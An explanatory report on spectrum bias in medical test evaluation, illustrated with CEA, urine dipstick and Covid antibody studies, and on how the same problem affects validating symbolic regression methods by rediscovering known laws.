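# Spectrum bias in medical testing and the validation of methods that rediscover known laws

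## How a medical test and a law-finding method are each validated

Spectrum bias is the error of measuring a medical test's accuracy on one mix of patients, often the plainly sick and the plainly healthy, and assuming that the result holds for a different mix, such as people who see a family doctor about a sore throat. Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978, and textbooks on diagnosis now cover it. A similar doubt applies to computer programs that search data for scientific laws. Developers usually check whether such a program can find a textbook law in data that follow that law. Success on this check leaves open how far a scientist should trust the program on data whose law nobody knows.

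Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) ask almost the same question in *ERBench*, and answer that the most credible method for discovering new laws is the one that most reliably recovers known laws. That seems a reasonable rule for choosing between methods. It is much less clear that the rule shows how often the chosen method will be right, and medicine has experience with that problem.

### What a study of a medical test measures

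A study of a diagnostic test compares the test's results with a reference standard, meaning the trusted answer for each patient, such as a biopsy or a bacterial culture. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition in whom the test is positive. Specificity is the share of people without the condition in whom the test is negative. A doctor with a result in hand needs a different number, the predictive value. The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are right, and the negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are right. Both depend on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the condition. Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017), in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, give the formula for positive results:

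positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

The top line is the share of all patients who are true positives. The bottom line adds the false positives.

A test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the case mix, meaning the proportions of easy, ambiguous and hard cases among the people tested. Doctors have often treated both as fixed, so that only the prevalence needs changing from one clinic to the next. Barton and colleagues reject this, citing an exercise test for coronary artery disease with an estimated sensitivity of 64% in men and 30% in women (though the figure for women rests on a sample of 37). *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (Newman and Kohn, 2020) explains that sensitivity depends on how ill the people with the disease are, and specificity on what the people without it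 have instead. A study that enrols mainly the "sickest of the sick" will overstate sensitivity, and one whose healthy group is the "wellest of the well" will overstate specificity. Leaving out the ambiguous patients inflates both.

Writers on diagnosis disagree about what to call this. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" because the variation is inherent in testing different groups. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve "bias" for variation that also changes how probable the disease is after a given result. Both terms are useful. The spectrum effect is the variation of accuracy with case mix, and spectrum bias is the mistake of applying an accuracy figure from one case mix to another without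 allowing for that variation.

### Why errors gather near the cut-off

Most diseases vary in degree. Diabetes, for instance, is defined by fasting blood glucose above a threshold of 7.0 millimoles per litre, and people's true levels range continuously from well below that threshold to well above it. Because measurement is noisy, a person whose true level is 7.1 could easily measure below 7, while a person at 12 almost never will. The test therefore errs mostly on people near the threshold, and its overall accuracy depends on how many of the people tested are near it.

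Usher-Smith and colleagues showed the size of this effect in a simulation. They gave every simulated person a true value, counted those at 7 or above as diseased, and based the test result on a noisy estimate of that value. In one population the true values formed a single bell curve, with many people close to the threshold. In another they formed two separate humps, with few people in between. Sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% for the single curve, but 98% and 99% for the two humps. Prevalence was 20% in both populations, so it cannot explain the difference. Researchers tend to get a two-humped sample when they take their patients from a hospital and their healthy controls from the community.

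Real blood samples show the same effect. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* (Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues, 2021) compared Covid antibody tests in 856 residents of a German county. The reference standard was a laboratory measure of how strongly each person's blood neutralised the virus. The researchers then removed the 241 people with intermediate values and repeated the calculation on the 615 clear-cut cases. Sensitivity rose from 85% to 96% for one test, from 89% to 98% for another and from 94% to 100% for a third. A fourth test, already at 97%, gained about two points. Specificity hardly changed, but it was already near 99% and had little room to rise. The researchers fixed the exclusion rule in advance and ran the analysis once, so they did not choose the rule to produce a large gap.

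### What the difference means for a doctor

Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the practical consequence with a hypothetical example. A family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with upper respiratory symptoms, about 10% of whom have such an infection. One published study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the same hospital's orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. Of 1,000 of the doctor's own patients, 100 have an infection. At the published accuracy, 97 of them would test positive, as would 27 of the 900 others. So 97 of the 124 positive results, or 78%, would be correct.

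Another study measured the same test in the general population and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. With these figures, the doctor's 1,000 patients yield 72 true positives and 72 false positives, so a positive result is right 50% of the time. The doctor took the usual precaution of using the correct prevalence in both calculations, but the first was still wrong because the first study's sensitivity and specificity did not apply to these patients.

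The numbers are illustrative, and the specificity of 92% at a prevalence of 10% looks a little too low, because in the single-curve simulation specificity was 95% at a prevalence of 20% and rose as prevalence fell. With a specificity of 95%, a positive result would be right about 62% of the time, still well below 78%.

### Accuracy as a weighted sum

A short formula covers all of these cases. Divide the cases into strata, such as mild, moderate and severe disease. If sᵢ is the share of cases in stratum i, and aᵢ is the accuracy of the test in that stratum, then the measured accuracy is

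A = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

where the shares add up to 1. For sensitivity the strata divide the people with the condition, and for specificity the people without it. Changing the shares changes the total even if the test performs exactly as before within every stratum, unless its accuracy happens to be the same in all of them.

Newman and Kohn give an example of how specificity depends on the mix of people without the disease. On an ultrasound scan at 13 weeks of pregnancy, a missing nasal bone is a sign of Down syndrome. The scan was correctly negative in 97.5% of 5,223 fetuses with no chromosomal abnormality, but in only 200 (68%) of another 295 fetuses with a chromosomal abnormality other than Down syndrome. Including these 295 lowers the specificity for Down syndrome only slightly, from 97.5% to 95.9%, because they make up only about 5% of the fetuses without Down syndrome. If they made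 up half, the specificity would be about 83%.

The formula correctly predicts accuracy in a new population only if the accuracy within each stratum is the same there. It may not be when the strata are coarse, because "severe" cases in one hospital can be more severe than in another.

### How a law-finding method is checked

Ordinary regression fits the numbers in a formula that a person has chosen. Symbolic regression also searches for the formula itself, combining operations such as addition, multiplication, logarithm and sine until it finds an expression that matches the data. It is attractive because the right formula should hold outside the range of the measurements. Kahlmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with an object cooling to room temperature. A polynomial that closely matched the first 35 minutes predicted later temperatures below room temperature, while a formula from PySR, a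 widely used symbolic regression program, extrapolated much better.

A rediscovery test checks whether a method recovers a law or structure that is already known. In symbolic regression, the tester takes a known formula, picks ranges for its variables, computes the outputs, perhaps adds noise, and gives the program only the table of numbers. The recovery rate is the share of problems on which the program returns the known formula. Kahlmeyer and colleagues count a formula as recovered if it differs from the true one by at most a constant offset or factor. On their 1,000 secret formulas, PySR had a recovery rate of 29%, another program had a rate of 5%, and three others recovered practically nothing. Researchers use the same kind of test for methods that extract a law or mechanism from a trained neural network.

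The same weighted sum gives a law-finding method's recovery rate on a benchmark. On physics formulas from the Feynman lectures, Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that PySR recovered nearly all of those with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. PySR would therefore recover about 90% of a benchmark with nine short formulas for every long one, and about 10% of a benchmark with the opposite proportions.

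### Matching the two fields term by term

| Medical testing | Law discovery |
|---|---|
| Patient | Dataset, or trained network |
| Diagnosis by the reference standard | Known equation |
| Sensitivity | Recovery rate |
| Specificity | Share of datasets with no law of the expected kind on which the method returns nothing |
| Positive predictive value | Share of returned formulas that are right |
| Case mix | Proportions of short and long formulas, clean and noisy data |
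| Patient near the cut-off | Data barely clean enough to single out one formula |

The comparison is imperfect because a diagnosis in these studies is yes or no, while a formula can be wrong in many ways. It can have the right shape but a wrong constant, lack a term, or bear no relation to the true formula. If the true formula is (x + y) × z and the program returns (x + y) + z, the recovery rate counts this as a failure. But the two formulas share four of their six distinct pieces, which is why Kahlmeyer and colleagues also report a score for partial overlap.

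Validation results depend on how strictly a correct answer is defined, which is partly a choice. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) introduced a scoring method that accepts functionally equivalent forms of an expression, and one package's recovery rate rose from 26.7% to 44.7% on the same set of problems. Similarly, Newman and Kohn describe a test for blocked leg arteries whose sensitivity rose from 73% to 86% and whose specificity fell from 83% to 76% when the definition of disease changed from 50% narrowing to 70%. A difference between two recovery rates may therefore come from the scoring rather than the case mix.

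Specificity gets much less attention in law discovery, although it is easy to test. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) generated data from a constant plus random noise, so that the input had no bearing on the output. Across three sample sizes and four noise levels, PySR with its default settings returned a needlessly complex formula every time, while a Bayesian program, which weighs each formula's fit against its prior plausibility, returned the constant every time. PySR failed because its default rule selects the formula at which the error drops most steeply for a small increase in complexity, and a constant has no simpler formula to improve on. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo helped develop the Bayesian program, and PySR might have done better with other settings. Still, a rediscovery test using only real laws could not have exposed the problem.

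Negative controls are cases known to lack the thing sought, so a sound method should find nothing in them. *From Data to Laws* (2026) includes two for a method that looks for conserved quantities such as energy: the Lorenz system, a well-known set of chaotic equations, and the double pendulum. By the paper's own scoring, the method correctly returned no law for either system at any noise level. Two systems are too few to estimate the method's specificity. It can also be harder to be sure that a law is absent than that one is present, and the double pendulum is an awkward choice because a frictionless one conserves energy. Returning no law for it is correct only if the simulated pendulum loses energy.

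The many ways of being wrong also change the arithmetic of trust. Let p be the share of datasets that have a law of the expected kind, r the recovery rate, w the share of those datasets on which the method returns a wrong formula, and q the specificity. Then the share of returned formulas that are right is

pr / (pr + pw + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The middle term in the denominator, pw, has no medical counterpart, because a patient who has the disease cannot have a false positive result. For a method that always returns a formula, w is 1 − r and q is zero, so the expression reduces to p × r. If every dataset has a law behind it, PySR's recovery rate of 29% means that 29% of its returned formulas are right. If only half the datasets have a law, the figure is under 15%. Both figures assume that the recovery rate is the same on the new data as on the benchmark, which is in doubt.

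The comparison in the row on borderline cases is also imperfect. A patient just over the threshold for diabetes has a true glucose level that a better test could find. But *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data* (Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues, 2022) showed that, for a finite dataset, no method can identify the true formula once the noise exceeds a certain level. Beyond that level, the sensible course is to collect more or cleaner data rather than improve the search program.

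A larger difficulty is that nobody knows the case mix of undiscovered laws, whereas a clinic can count its patients. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark that generates artificial worlds at random and discards those that match a named law, gives a small indication of how special textbook laws may be. In the two generators where single-equation laws turned up, such as power laws and the standard curves for molecules binding to a surface, they made up 0.4% of the draws. Nature is not a random generator, so the figure is weak evidence about real science, but it suggests that a benchmark of famous laws covers only a small part of the range of possible laws.

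### Whether anyone has made this comparison before

Searches using several wordings found no paper on law discovery that uses the term "spectrum bias", but researchers in the field have raised the same concern. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo write that any benchmark "will be biased in certain ways" and that researchers end up tuning their algorithms to whichever benchmark the field has adopted. Kahlmeyer and colleagues acknowledge "inherent selection biases" in their own benchmark. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) sets apart datasets whose formulas have a physical meaning and whose variables cover realistic ranges, which is in effect a concern about case mix.

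In machine learning more broadly, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses the term "evaluation bias" for benchmark data that do not represent the target population. Its example is two collections of face images in which dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the pictures. Overall accuracy weights each group by its share of the pictures, so a program that failed on all of those faces would lose at most 7.4 or 4.4 percentage points. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which asks when benchmark scores can support scientific conclusions, takes its model from psychological and educational testing. This report combines two separate literatures to make the comparison with diagnostic tests, and the pairings in the table are not established usage in either.

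## Three medical tests that did better on clear-cut patients

Carcinoembryonic antigen, or CEA, is a protein that bowel tumours release into the blood. Phil Gold and Samuel Freedman described it in 1965 after finding it in cancers of the digestive tract and in the gut of human fetuses, hence the name. In 1969 their research group published a blood test for CEA with almost perfect results, but within a few years other hospitals were getting much worse ones. This is the classic example of spectrum bias, although laboratories, cut-offs and patients all changed at once, which makes the effect of the patients hard to separate from the rest. A 1992 urine dipstick study and the 2021 Covid antibody study isolate that effect much better.

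### A blood test for bowel cancer

In the CEA test, a technician mixes the patient's serum with a small amount of antibody that binds CEA, then adds a fixed dose of radioactive CEA. Any CEA from the patient has already taken up some of the antibody, so less of the radioactive CEA can bind. The technician measures the radioactivity and reads the patient's CEA level from a curve made with known amounts. The 1969 version could detect 2.5 nanograms per millilitre.

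LeBel, Deodhar and Brown summarise the original findings in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* (1972). The test was positive in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, and the antigen disappeared from the blood once surgeons had removed the whole tumour. It was negative in healthy people and in patients with benign or malignant diseases of other organ systems. The sensitivity was therefore 97%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 86% to just over 99%, so chance in a small sample does not easily explain the much lower figures that followed.

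Gold and Goldenberg recall in *The Carcinoembryonic Antigen (CEA)* (1997) that the first data came from patients with established colon cancer, and that word spread, despite warnings, that "the definitive test for bowel cancer was at hand".

The controls were also clear-cut. A doctor who suspects bowel cancer rarely needs help telling it from good health or lung disease. It is harder to tell it from other bowel disorders with similar symptoms, such as colitis and diverticulitis, and the summary by LeBel and colleagues mentions no controls with those disorders. Their own study at the Cleveland Clinic included 38 such controls. They used a modified Montreal test, ran it blind and in duplicate, and counted any result above 1 nanogram per millilitre as positive.

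| Patients in Cleveland | Positive for CEA | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer of the colon or rectum | 46 of 56 | 82% |
| Inflammation through the full bowel wall | 14 of 18 | 78% |
| Chronic inflammation of the bowel lining | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Diverticulitis | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Benign disease outside the digestive tract | 12 of 13 | 92% |
| Healthy people | 2 of 14 | 14% |

The test's specificity was 86% when measured against the healthy people alone, but 26% when measured against the 38 patients with inflamed bowels. In the second comparison, a positive result gave almost no information about whether a patient had cancer. The groups are small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

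The inventors' own laboratory in Montreal also got false positives in patients with other diseases, so poor technique in Cleveland does not fully explain them. The two laboratories independently tested 21 samples, including seven from people with no sign of cancer (six with colitis and one with lupus), and all seven were positive in both laboratories. Cleveland did have trouble running the test at first. Only 60% of its earliest samples were usable, and in those the test found just 65% of bowel cancers.

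Even "patients with colitis" turned out to be too broad a category. Moore and colleagues found only one positive result among 41 people with colitis. LeBel and colleagues thought severity might explain the difference, since their own patients were extremely ill and needed surgery, while most of Moore's were outpatients. That is plausible, but nobody tested both groups of patients in the same laboratory to check.

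Sensitivity varied just as much with the stage of the cancer. In the Dukes system, which doctors long used to grade bowel cancer, stage A is confined to the bowel wall, B has grown through it, C has reached nearby lymph nodes and D has spread to distant organs. In a later series of 318 patients, all operated on by one surgeon between 1981 and 1986, CEA before surgery exceeded 5 nanograms per millilitre in 0%, 32%, 48% and 79% of patients at stages A to D. Gold and Goldenberg cite another series with a similar gradient, from 18% at stage A to 79% in the more advanced part of stage C. With the surgeon's figures, sensitivity would be about 64% in a sample split evenly between stages C and D, but 16% in one split evenly between A and B.

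However, no mix of those four stages can produce 97%, because even the most advanced patients reached only 79%. Something else must have contributed to the 1969 result, possibly the lower cut-off. It would have caught more cancers but also flagged more healthy people. In large surveys that Gold and Goldenberg cite, 13 to 15% of apparently healthy people had CEA levels of 2.5 or more, against 2 to 5% at a cut-off of 5. These numbers therefore don't fully support the usual account, in which advanced cancers explain all of CEA's early success.

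The hardest use of the test would be finding cancer in people who feel well. Researchers studied this with stored blood from a British trial of ovarian cancer screening that took samples from women every year. They picked 40 women who later developed bowel cancer, half at an early stage and half at a late one. At a cut-off of 5, CEA flagged 25% of the cancers in samples from the year before diagnosis and 14% in samples from the year before that. Lowering the cut-off to 2.5 raised the share flagged in the final year to 57.5%, but specificity fell from 95% to 81%.

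CEA proved useful after surgery, when doctors measure it repeatedly because a sustained rise often signals that the cancer has returned. It failed as a screening test, but many doctors were slow to accept this. Gold and Goldenberg mention a 1979 study in which more than half of physicians still thought it worthwhile for the initial detection of colon cancer.

### Two faults in the early studies

Ransohoff and Feinstein examined CEA in 1978 to find out why so many tests entered practice with excellent results and then disappointed. Their other example was the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which was meant to tell bacterial infection from other causes of fever. A technician mixes blood with a pale yellow dye, which turns dark blue in white blood cells that are fighting bacteria, and then uses a microscope to count the share of cells with blue deposits. Early reports on this test were also enthusiastic,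 but later ones were not.

They argued that two separate faults could have misled the early investigators. One was too narrow a spectrum of patients, either among those with the disease or among those without it. The other was a lack of independence between the test and the diagnosis. A technician who knows that a patient has pneumonia may count a doubtful cell as blue. The test result can also affect the diagnosis, when a doctor is swayed by it or orders further investigations only for patients who tested positive.

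This could easily have happened among Moore's 41 patients with colitis. Surgeons operated on the only one who tested positive and found a cancer, so the result counted as correct. The Cleveland paper does not give the reason for the operation. If it was the positive test, then a patient with an equally hidden cancer and a negative test would have had no operation and would have been counted as a correct negative.

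Reweighting can sometimes correct for too narrow a spectrum of patients, but not for test readings that were influenced by the diagnosis. A study with a narrow spectrum may still contain good measurements. If it enrolled both mild and severe cases and reports accuracy separately for each, a reader can reweight the figures to match the mix of patients at another clinic.

Knowing about the patient changes how a test is read, and Elie and Coste measured this effect by reanalysing a French study. In that study, 1,781 women had a cervical smear and a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Earlier abnormal smears had brought 461 of the women to a referral clinic, and the other 1,320 were attending for routine screening. Pathologists first read the smears in the ordinary way. The smears were then read twice more without any knowledge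 of the woman's history, and an expert settled any disagreements.

In the referral clinic, ordinary reading had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 60%, while blind reading had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 77%. Apparently, pathologists who knew that a woman had a history of abnormal smears were more willing to call the new one abnormal, which raised sensitivity by four points but lowered specificity by 17. In the screening group, the ordinary readers were slightly less willing than the blind ones to call a smear abnormal, with a sensitivity of 70% against 75% and a specificity of 94% against 92%. Some of the difference between ordinary and blind reading may come from the extra care of a double reading.

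A rediscovery test can also lack independence because the tester knows the target formula. The tester may use that knowledge, even unintentionally, when choosing the program's settings, deciding when to stop the search, or judging whether an untidy output is the right law.

### The urine dipstick

A dipstick for urinary tract infection is a strip of paper or plastic with chemical pads that change colour. One pad reacts to leukocyte esterase, an enzyme from white blood cells, and another to nitrite, which many of the bacteria that cause these infections produce. In *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues (1992) examined whether the dipstick's sensitivity depended on how obviously ill the patient was.

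The researchers enrolled 366 consecutive adults at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic whose clinicians had ordered a urine test to confirm or rule out an infection. Before the dipstick test and culture, the clinician recorded the patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Technologists who did not know the estimate then did both tests. The dipstick counted as positive if either pad reacted, and the reference standard for infection was a culture with more than 100,000 bacterial colonies per millilitre.

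In the 107 patients whose clinicians had put the probability above 50%, most of whom had many typical symptoms, the dipstick had a sensitivity of 92% (95% confidence interval 82 to 98%). In the other 259, its sensitivity was 56%. This second estimate is imprecise, but its upper confidence limit of 79% is below the lower limit for the first group, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

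The dipstick study is much better evidence than the history of CEA. It used the same dipstick, laboratory and reference standard for everyone and enrolled patients consecutively, and its blinding dealt with the second of the 1978 faults. The clinicians also recorded their estimates in advance, so hindsight could not affect which group each patient went into.

Some people carry large numbers of bacteria in their urine without being ill, and a culture cannot distinguish them from people with an infection. Such carriers are probably more common among patients with few symptoms. If so, some of the "infections" that the dipstick missed in the 259 patients were not ones a doctor would want to treat, and the test works better in this group than the 56% figure indicates. The abstract does not give enough data to estimate how much better.

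Lachs and colleagues suggest that this result may explain why earlier studies disagreed. If nine out of ten infected patients in a study come from the high-suspicion group, the study will report a sensitivity of about 88%. If only three out of ten do, it will report about 67%, even with the same dipstick used equally well.

Doctors are likely to treat a patient with every typical symptom whatever the dipstick shows. They need the test more when a patient's symptoms are vague, but it helped least in those patients, missing 44% of positive cultures.

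### Antibody tests with the borderline cases removed

The dipstick comparison still involves two groups of people, who may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Einhauser and colleagues avoided this problem in the Covid study by scoring the tests on a single sample, with and without its borderline cases.

The neutralisation assay, their reference standard, measures how far a technician can dilute a blood sample before it stops blocking half of the virus particles, which in this case were a harmless virus carrying the Covid spike protein. The researchers counted a value of 20 or more as positive. The borderline cases, 28% of the sample, were those with a value between 1 and 100, a range that includes the cut-off. Without them, the sample consisted of people with practically no neutralising antibodies and people with plenty. Developers had similar material in early 2020, when they relied on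 stored blood from before the pandemic and samples from patients with confirmed and often severe infections.

The table compares each test's sensitivity before and after the deletion with the figure supplied by its manufacturer or, for the laboratory's own test, by its developers.

| Test | Everyone | Clear-cut cases only | Gain in points | Manufacturer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% | 2.4 | 99.5% |
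| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% | 6.1 | 98.8% |
| In-house test | 89.2% | 98.2% | 9.0 | 96% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% | 10.6 | 97.3% |

In the full sample, the tests scored 2 to 12 points below the manufacturers' figures. After the deletion, every test was within about 2 points of those figures, and two slightly exceeded them. The in-house test was Einhauser and colleagues' own, and their 2020 validation, which used patients with symptoms, some of them in hospital, had also overestimated its performance.

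This is the cleanest of the three demonstrations because the second calculation differs from the first only in leaving some people out. All the tests used the same blood sample from each person, and the instruments, cut-offs, staff and reference standard were identical in both calculations, so the tests themselves cannot have improved. The participants also came from a random draw of residents, with weights to correct for the researchers having kept nearly everyone who tested positive on an earlier test but only some of those who tested negative.

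The experiment cannot prove that the manufacturers' figures were too high for this reason. The manufacturers measured sensitivity against an earlier positive PCR test for the virus, not against neutralising antibodies, so the close match may be partly luck. The neutralisation assay also makes errors, and these too should be most common near its cut-off. When an antibody test disagreed with it about a borderline sample, the antibody test may sometimes have been right. Deleting the borderline band removed those disagreements as well as the genuine misses, so the gain of 2 to 11 points reflects both the difficulty of the cases and errors in the reference standard.

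Einhauser and colleagues noticed that the tests licensed earliest gained the most. They attribute this to later developers having a more varied collection of samples to work with. If they are right, that is encouraging, because it means a better case mix during development produces a more robust test. But four tests provide only a hint, and the newest may simply have been the best, with the least room to gain.

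A large overestimate of a test's sensitivity can matter little to a person receiving a result when the condition is uncommon and false positives are rare. Here, about 9% of the population had antibodies, and few people without them tested positive. For the YHLO test, the deletion raised the share of positive results that were right only from 93.5% to 94.9%, and lowered the share of negative results that were wrong from 1.4% to 0.4%. However, a survey that used the test to count past infections would miss more of them than its designers expected.

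### The argument over the word "bias"

Ransohoff and Feinstein treated "spectrum" and "bias" as separate problems in their 1978 paper, *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, and never used the phrase "spectrum bias". Later writers joined the words and often applied the phrase to any difference in accuracy between groups of patients, which is how Lachs and colleagues define it.

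In their 2002 article *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, Mulherin and Miller objected to the word "bias", which normally means that a flaw in a study has produced a wrong answer. A dipstick can really have a sensitivity of 92% in one group and 56% in another, and a study that reports both figures is not flawed. They preferred "spectrum effect" for this kind of variation.

In 2004, Goehring, Perrier and Morabia kept both terms, spectrum effect and spectrum bias, and used likelihood ratios to distinguish them. Elie and Coste adopted this distinction for their analysis of cervical smears. The positive likelihood ratio is the share of diseased people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who test positive. Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. The negative likelihood ratio does the same for a negative result.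 On this view, a spectrum effect is a spectrum bias only if the likelihood ratios also differ between groups, because only then does a doctor who ignores the difference misjudge the patient's chance of disease.

Elie and Coste also found that some factors overlapped. Smoking, education and European origin each seemed to affect the accuracy of the smear when analysed separately, but dropped out of a regression model that included age, the type of clinic and infection with human papillomavirus, the cause of most cervical cancer. With ordinary reading of the smears, the virus and the type of clinic changed the likelihood ratios, so they counted as sources of bias. Age changed sensitivity or specificity but had no detectable effect of its own on the likelihood ratios, so it counted only as an effect.

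The trouble with this line is that the two likelihood ratios together fix sensitivity and specificity. Write s for sensitivity, f for the share of healthy people who test positive, L₊ = s/f for the positive ratio and L₋ = (1 − s)/(1 − f) for the negative one. Provided the test carries some information, solving for s and f gives

f = (1 − L₋) / (L₊ − L₋) and s = L₊ × f

The two likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity, so any spectrum effect must change at least one of the ratios. For example, a test might be positive in 60% of diseased people and 6% of healthy people in one group, and in 80% and 8% in another. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 10 in both groups. A negative result multiplies them by 0.43 in the first group and 0.22 in the second, so it is much more reassuring in the second.

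An "effect without bias" can then only mean that the change is either harmless for one of the two possible test results or too small for the study to detect. Age in the smear study looks like the second case. Before adjustment for other factors, the positive likelihood ratio was 11.7 in women under 35 and 6.8 in older women.

Willis (2008), in *Spectrum bias*, starts from the doctor's position instead. A doctor needs to know how a test performs in the patient's subgroup, but studies tend to report a weighted average over a broad population. This fits the simpler distinction between a spectrum effect, where a test's accuracy varies between subgroups, and spectrum bias, where someone misapplies an accuracy figure. That distinction doesn't require likelihood ratios. The dipstick's two sensitivities are a spectrum effect, and a doctor who relied on the 92% figure for a patient with vague symptoms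 would commit spectrum bias.

The cervical smears show that such a mistake can make a positive result look either more or less reliable than it is. With ordinary reading, the pooled figures for all 1,781 women give a positive likelihood ratio of about 9. In the referral clinic, where 62% of the women had the disease, that ratio implies that about 94% of positive smears were right, but the true share was 79%. In routine screening, where 5% had the disease, it implies 33%, but the true share was 41%.

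## How much patient selection inflates accuracy, and the rules medicine adopted

The CEA, dipstick and antibody studies are good examples of spectrum bias because the effect is easy to see in them, but for the same reason they are a poor guide to its usual size. A better estimate needs many tests and a single number for each one's accuracy.

### The diagnostic odds ratio

Most researchers who compare tests in this way use the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds of a positive result in people without it:

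diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] ÷ [(1 − specificity) / specificity]

If a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each, the odds of a positive result are 9 to 1 in people with the disease and 1 to 9 in healthy people. The diagnostic odds ratio is the first odds divided by the second, or 81. An uninformative test has a ratio of 1.

The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with a certain design feature, divided by the ratio in studies of the same test without that feature. A value of 1 means the feature makes no difference, and a value above 1 means it makes tests look more accurate.

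In 1999 Lijmer and colleagues estimated how much patient selection inflates accuracy, using 184 studies containing 218 evaluations of tests. Some studies had recruited people with the disease and a separate control group, while others had tested the kind of patients who would get the test in practice. The first design gave diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as the second (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

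A threefold difference in the diagnostic odds ratio can mean a difference of only six percentage points in sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a study with separate controls reports 90% for both. Each has odds of 9 to 1, so the diagnostic odds ratio is 9 × 9 = 81. Dividing by 3 leaves 27. If the loss falls equally on both measures, each has odds of √27, or about 5.2 to 1, which is 84%. The test is then wrong in 16% of people instead of 10%. In a clinic where a tenth of patients have the disease, the share of positive results that are correct drops from 50% to 37%.

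The odds ratio doesn't show whether the loss is in sensitivity or specificity. A sensitivity of 75% with a specificity of 90% also gives a ratio of 27. The ratio also magnifies small changes near 100%. When the borderline cases were left out of the Covid study, the best antibody test gained 2.4 points of sensitivity and the worst gained 10.6, yet the odds rose more for the best.

The table shows the same calculation for other design features, including some from a 2006 analysis by Rutjes and colleagues. If a study with the feature reports 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the last column gives the values to expect without it.

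| Feature of the study | Relative diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | Expected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate control group (Lijmer) | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 84% |
| Different reference standards for positive and negative results (Lijmer) | 2.2 (1.5 to 3.3) | 86% |
| Reference standard read with knowledge of the test result (Lijmer) | 1.3 (1.0 to 1.9) | 89% |
| Severe cases and healthy controls (Rutjes) | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 80% |
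| Patients not enrolled consecutively (Rutjes) | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) | 88% |
| Data collected retrospectively (Rutjes) | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) | 88% |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test (Rutjes) | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) | 93% |

### How far to trust these estimates

Rutjes and colleagues analysed 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which Lijmer's group had used. Their figure of 4.9 for severe cases and healthy controls most closely matches the textbook description of spectrum bias, but it is very weak evidence because it comes from only five studies in two meta-analyses. The meta-analysis of a blood test for certain bacterial infections showed severe overestimation, and the one of a questionnaire about alcohol abuse showed much less. The confidence interval is so wide that a reported 90% could correspond to a true value anywhere from 60%, a huge inflation, to 92%,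 a slight understatement.

Lijmer's 3.0 is a better estimate, but its confidence interval is probably too narrow because Lijmer's group used a fixed-effects model, which assumes that a design flaw has the same effect on every test. Rutjes and colleagues let the effect vary between meta-analyses, and their intervals were wider despite having more than twice as many studies.

Other reviews have reached mixed results. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2013) reports consistent evidence that recruiting cases and controls separately affects accuracy, and generally affects sensitivity more than specificity. But an analysis of 705 studies in 49 meta-analyses found no statistically significant effect of that design and large differences between meta-analyses. The effect is most likely real but varies a great deal from test to test,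 so an average of 3 would be a poor correction factor for any particular test.

The effect of patient selection on measured accuracy can vary from test to test. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* pools studies of blood tests for a mosquito-borne virus. For tests that detect early antibodies, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 99% in studies with separate controls, against 83% and 96% in the other studies. The relative diagnostic odds ratio was about 16, although the confidence intervals for the two sensitivities overlap. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reports almost no change after excluding four studies whose controls had not been suspected of having the disease. These assays look for the DNA of tuberculosis bacteria, which should be absent from both healthy people and patients with back pain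 from another cause, so the choice of controls may not matter much. However, only five studies remained, and the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

Invented examples tend to be more extreme than the average. For example, the two sets of figures for Usher-Smith and colleagues' hypothetical infection test imply a relative diagnostic odds ratio of about 35.

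### Samples that make a test look worse

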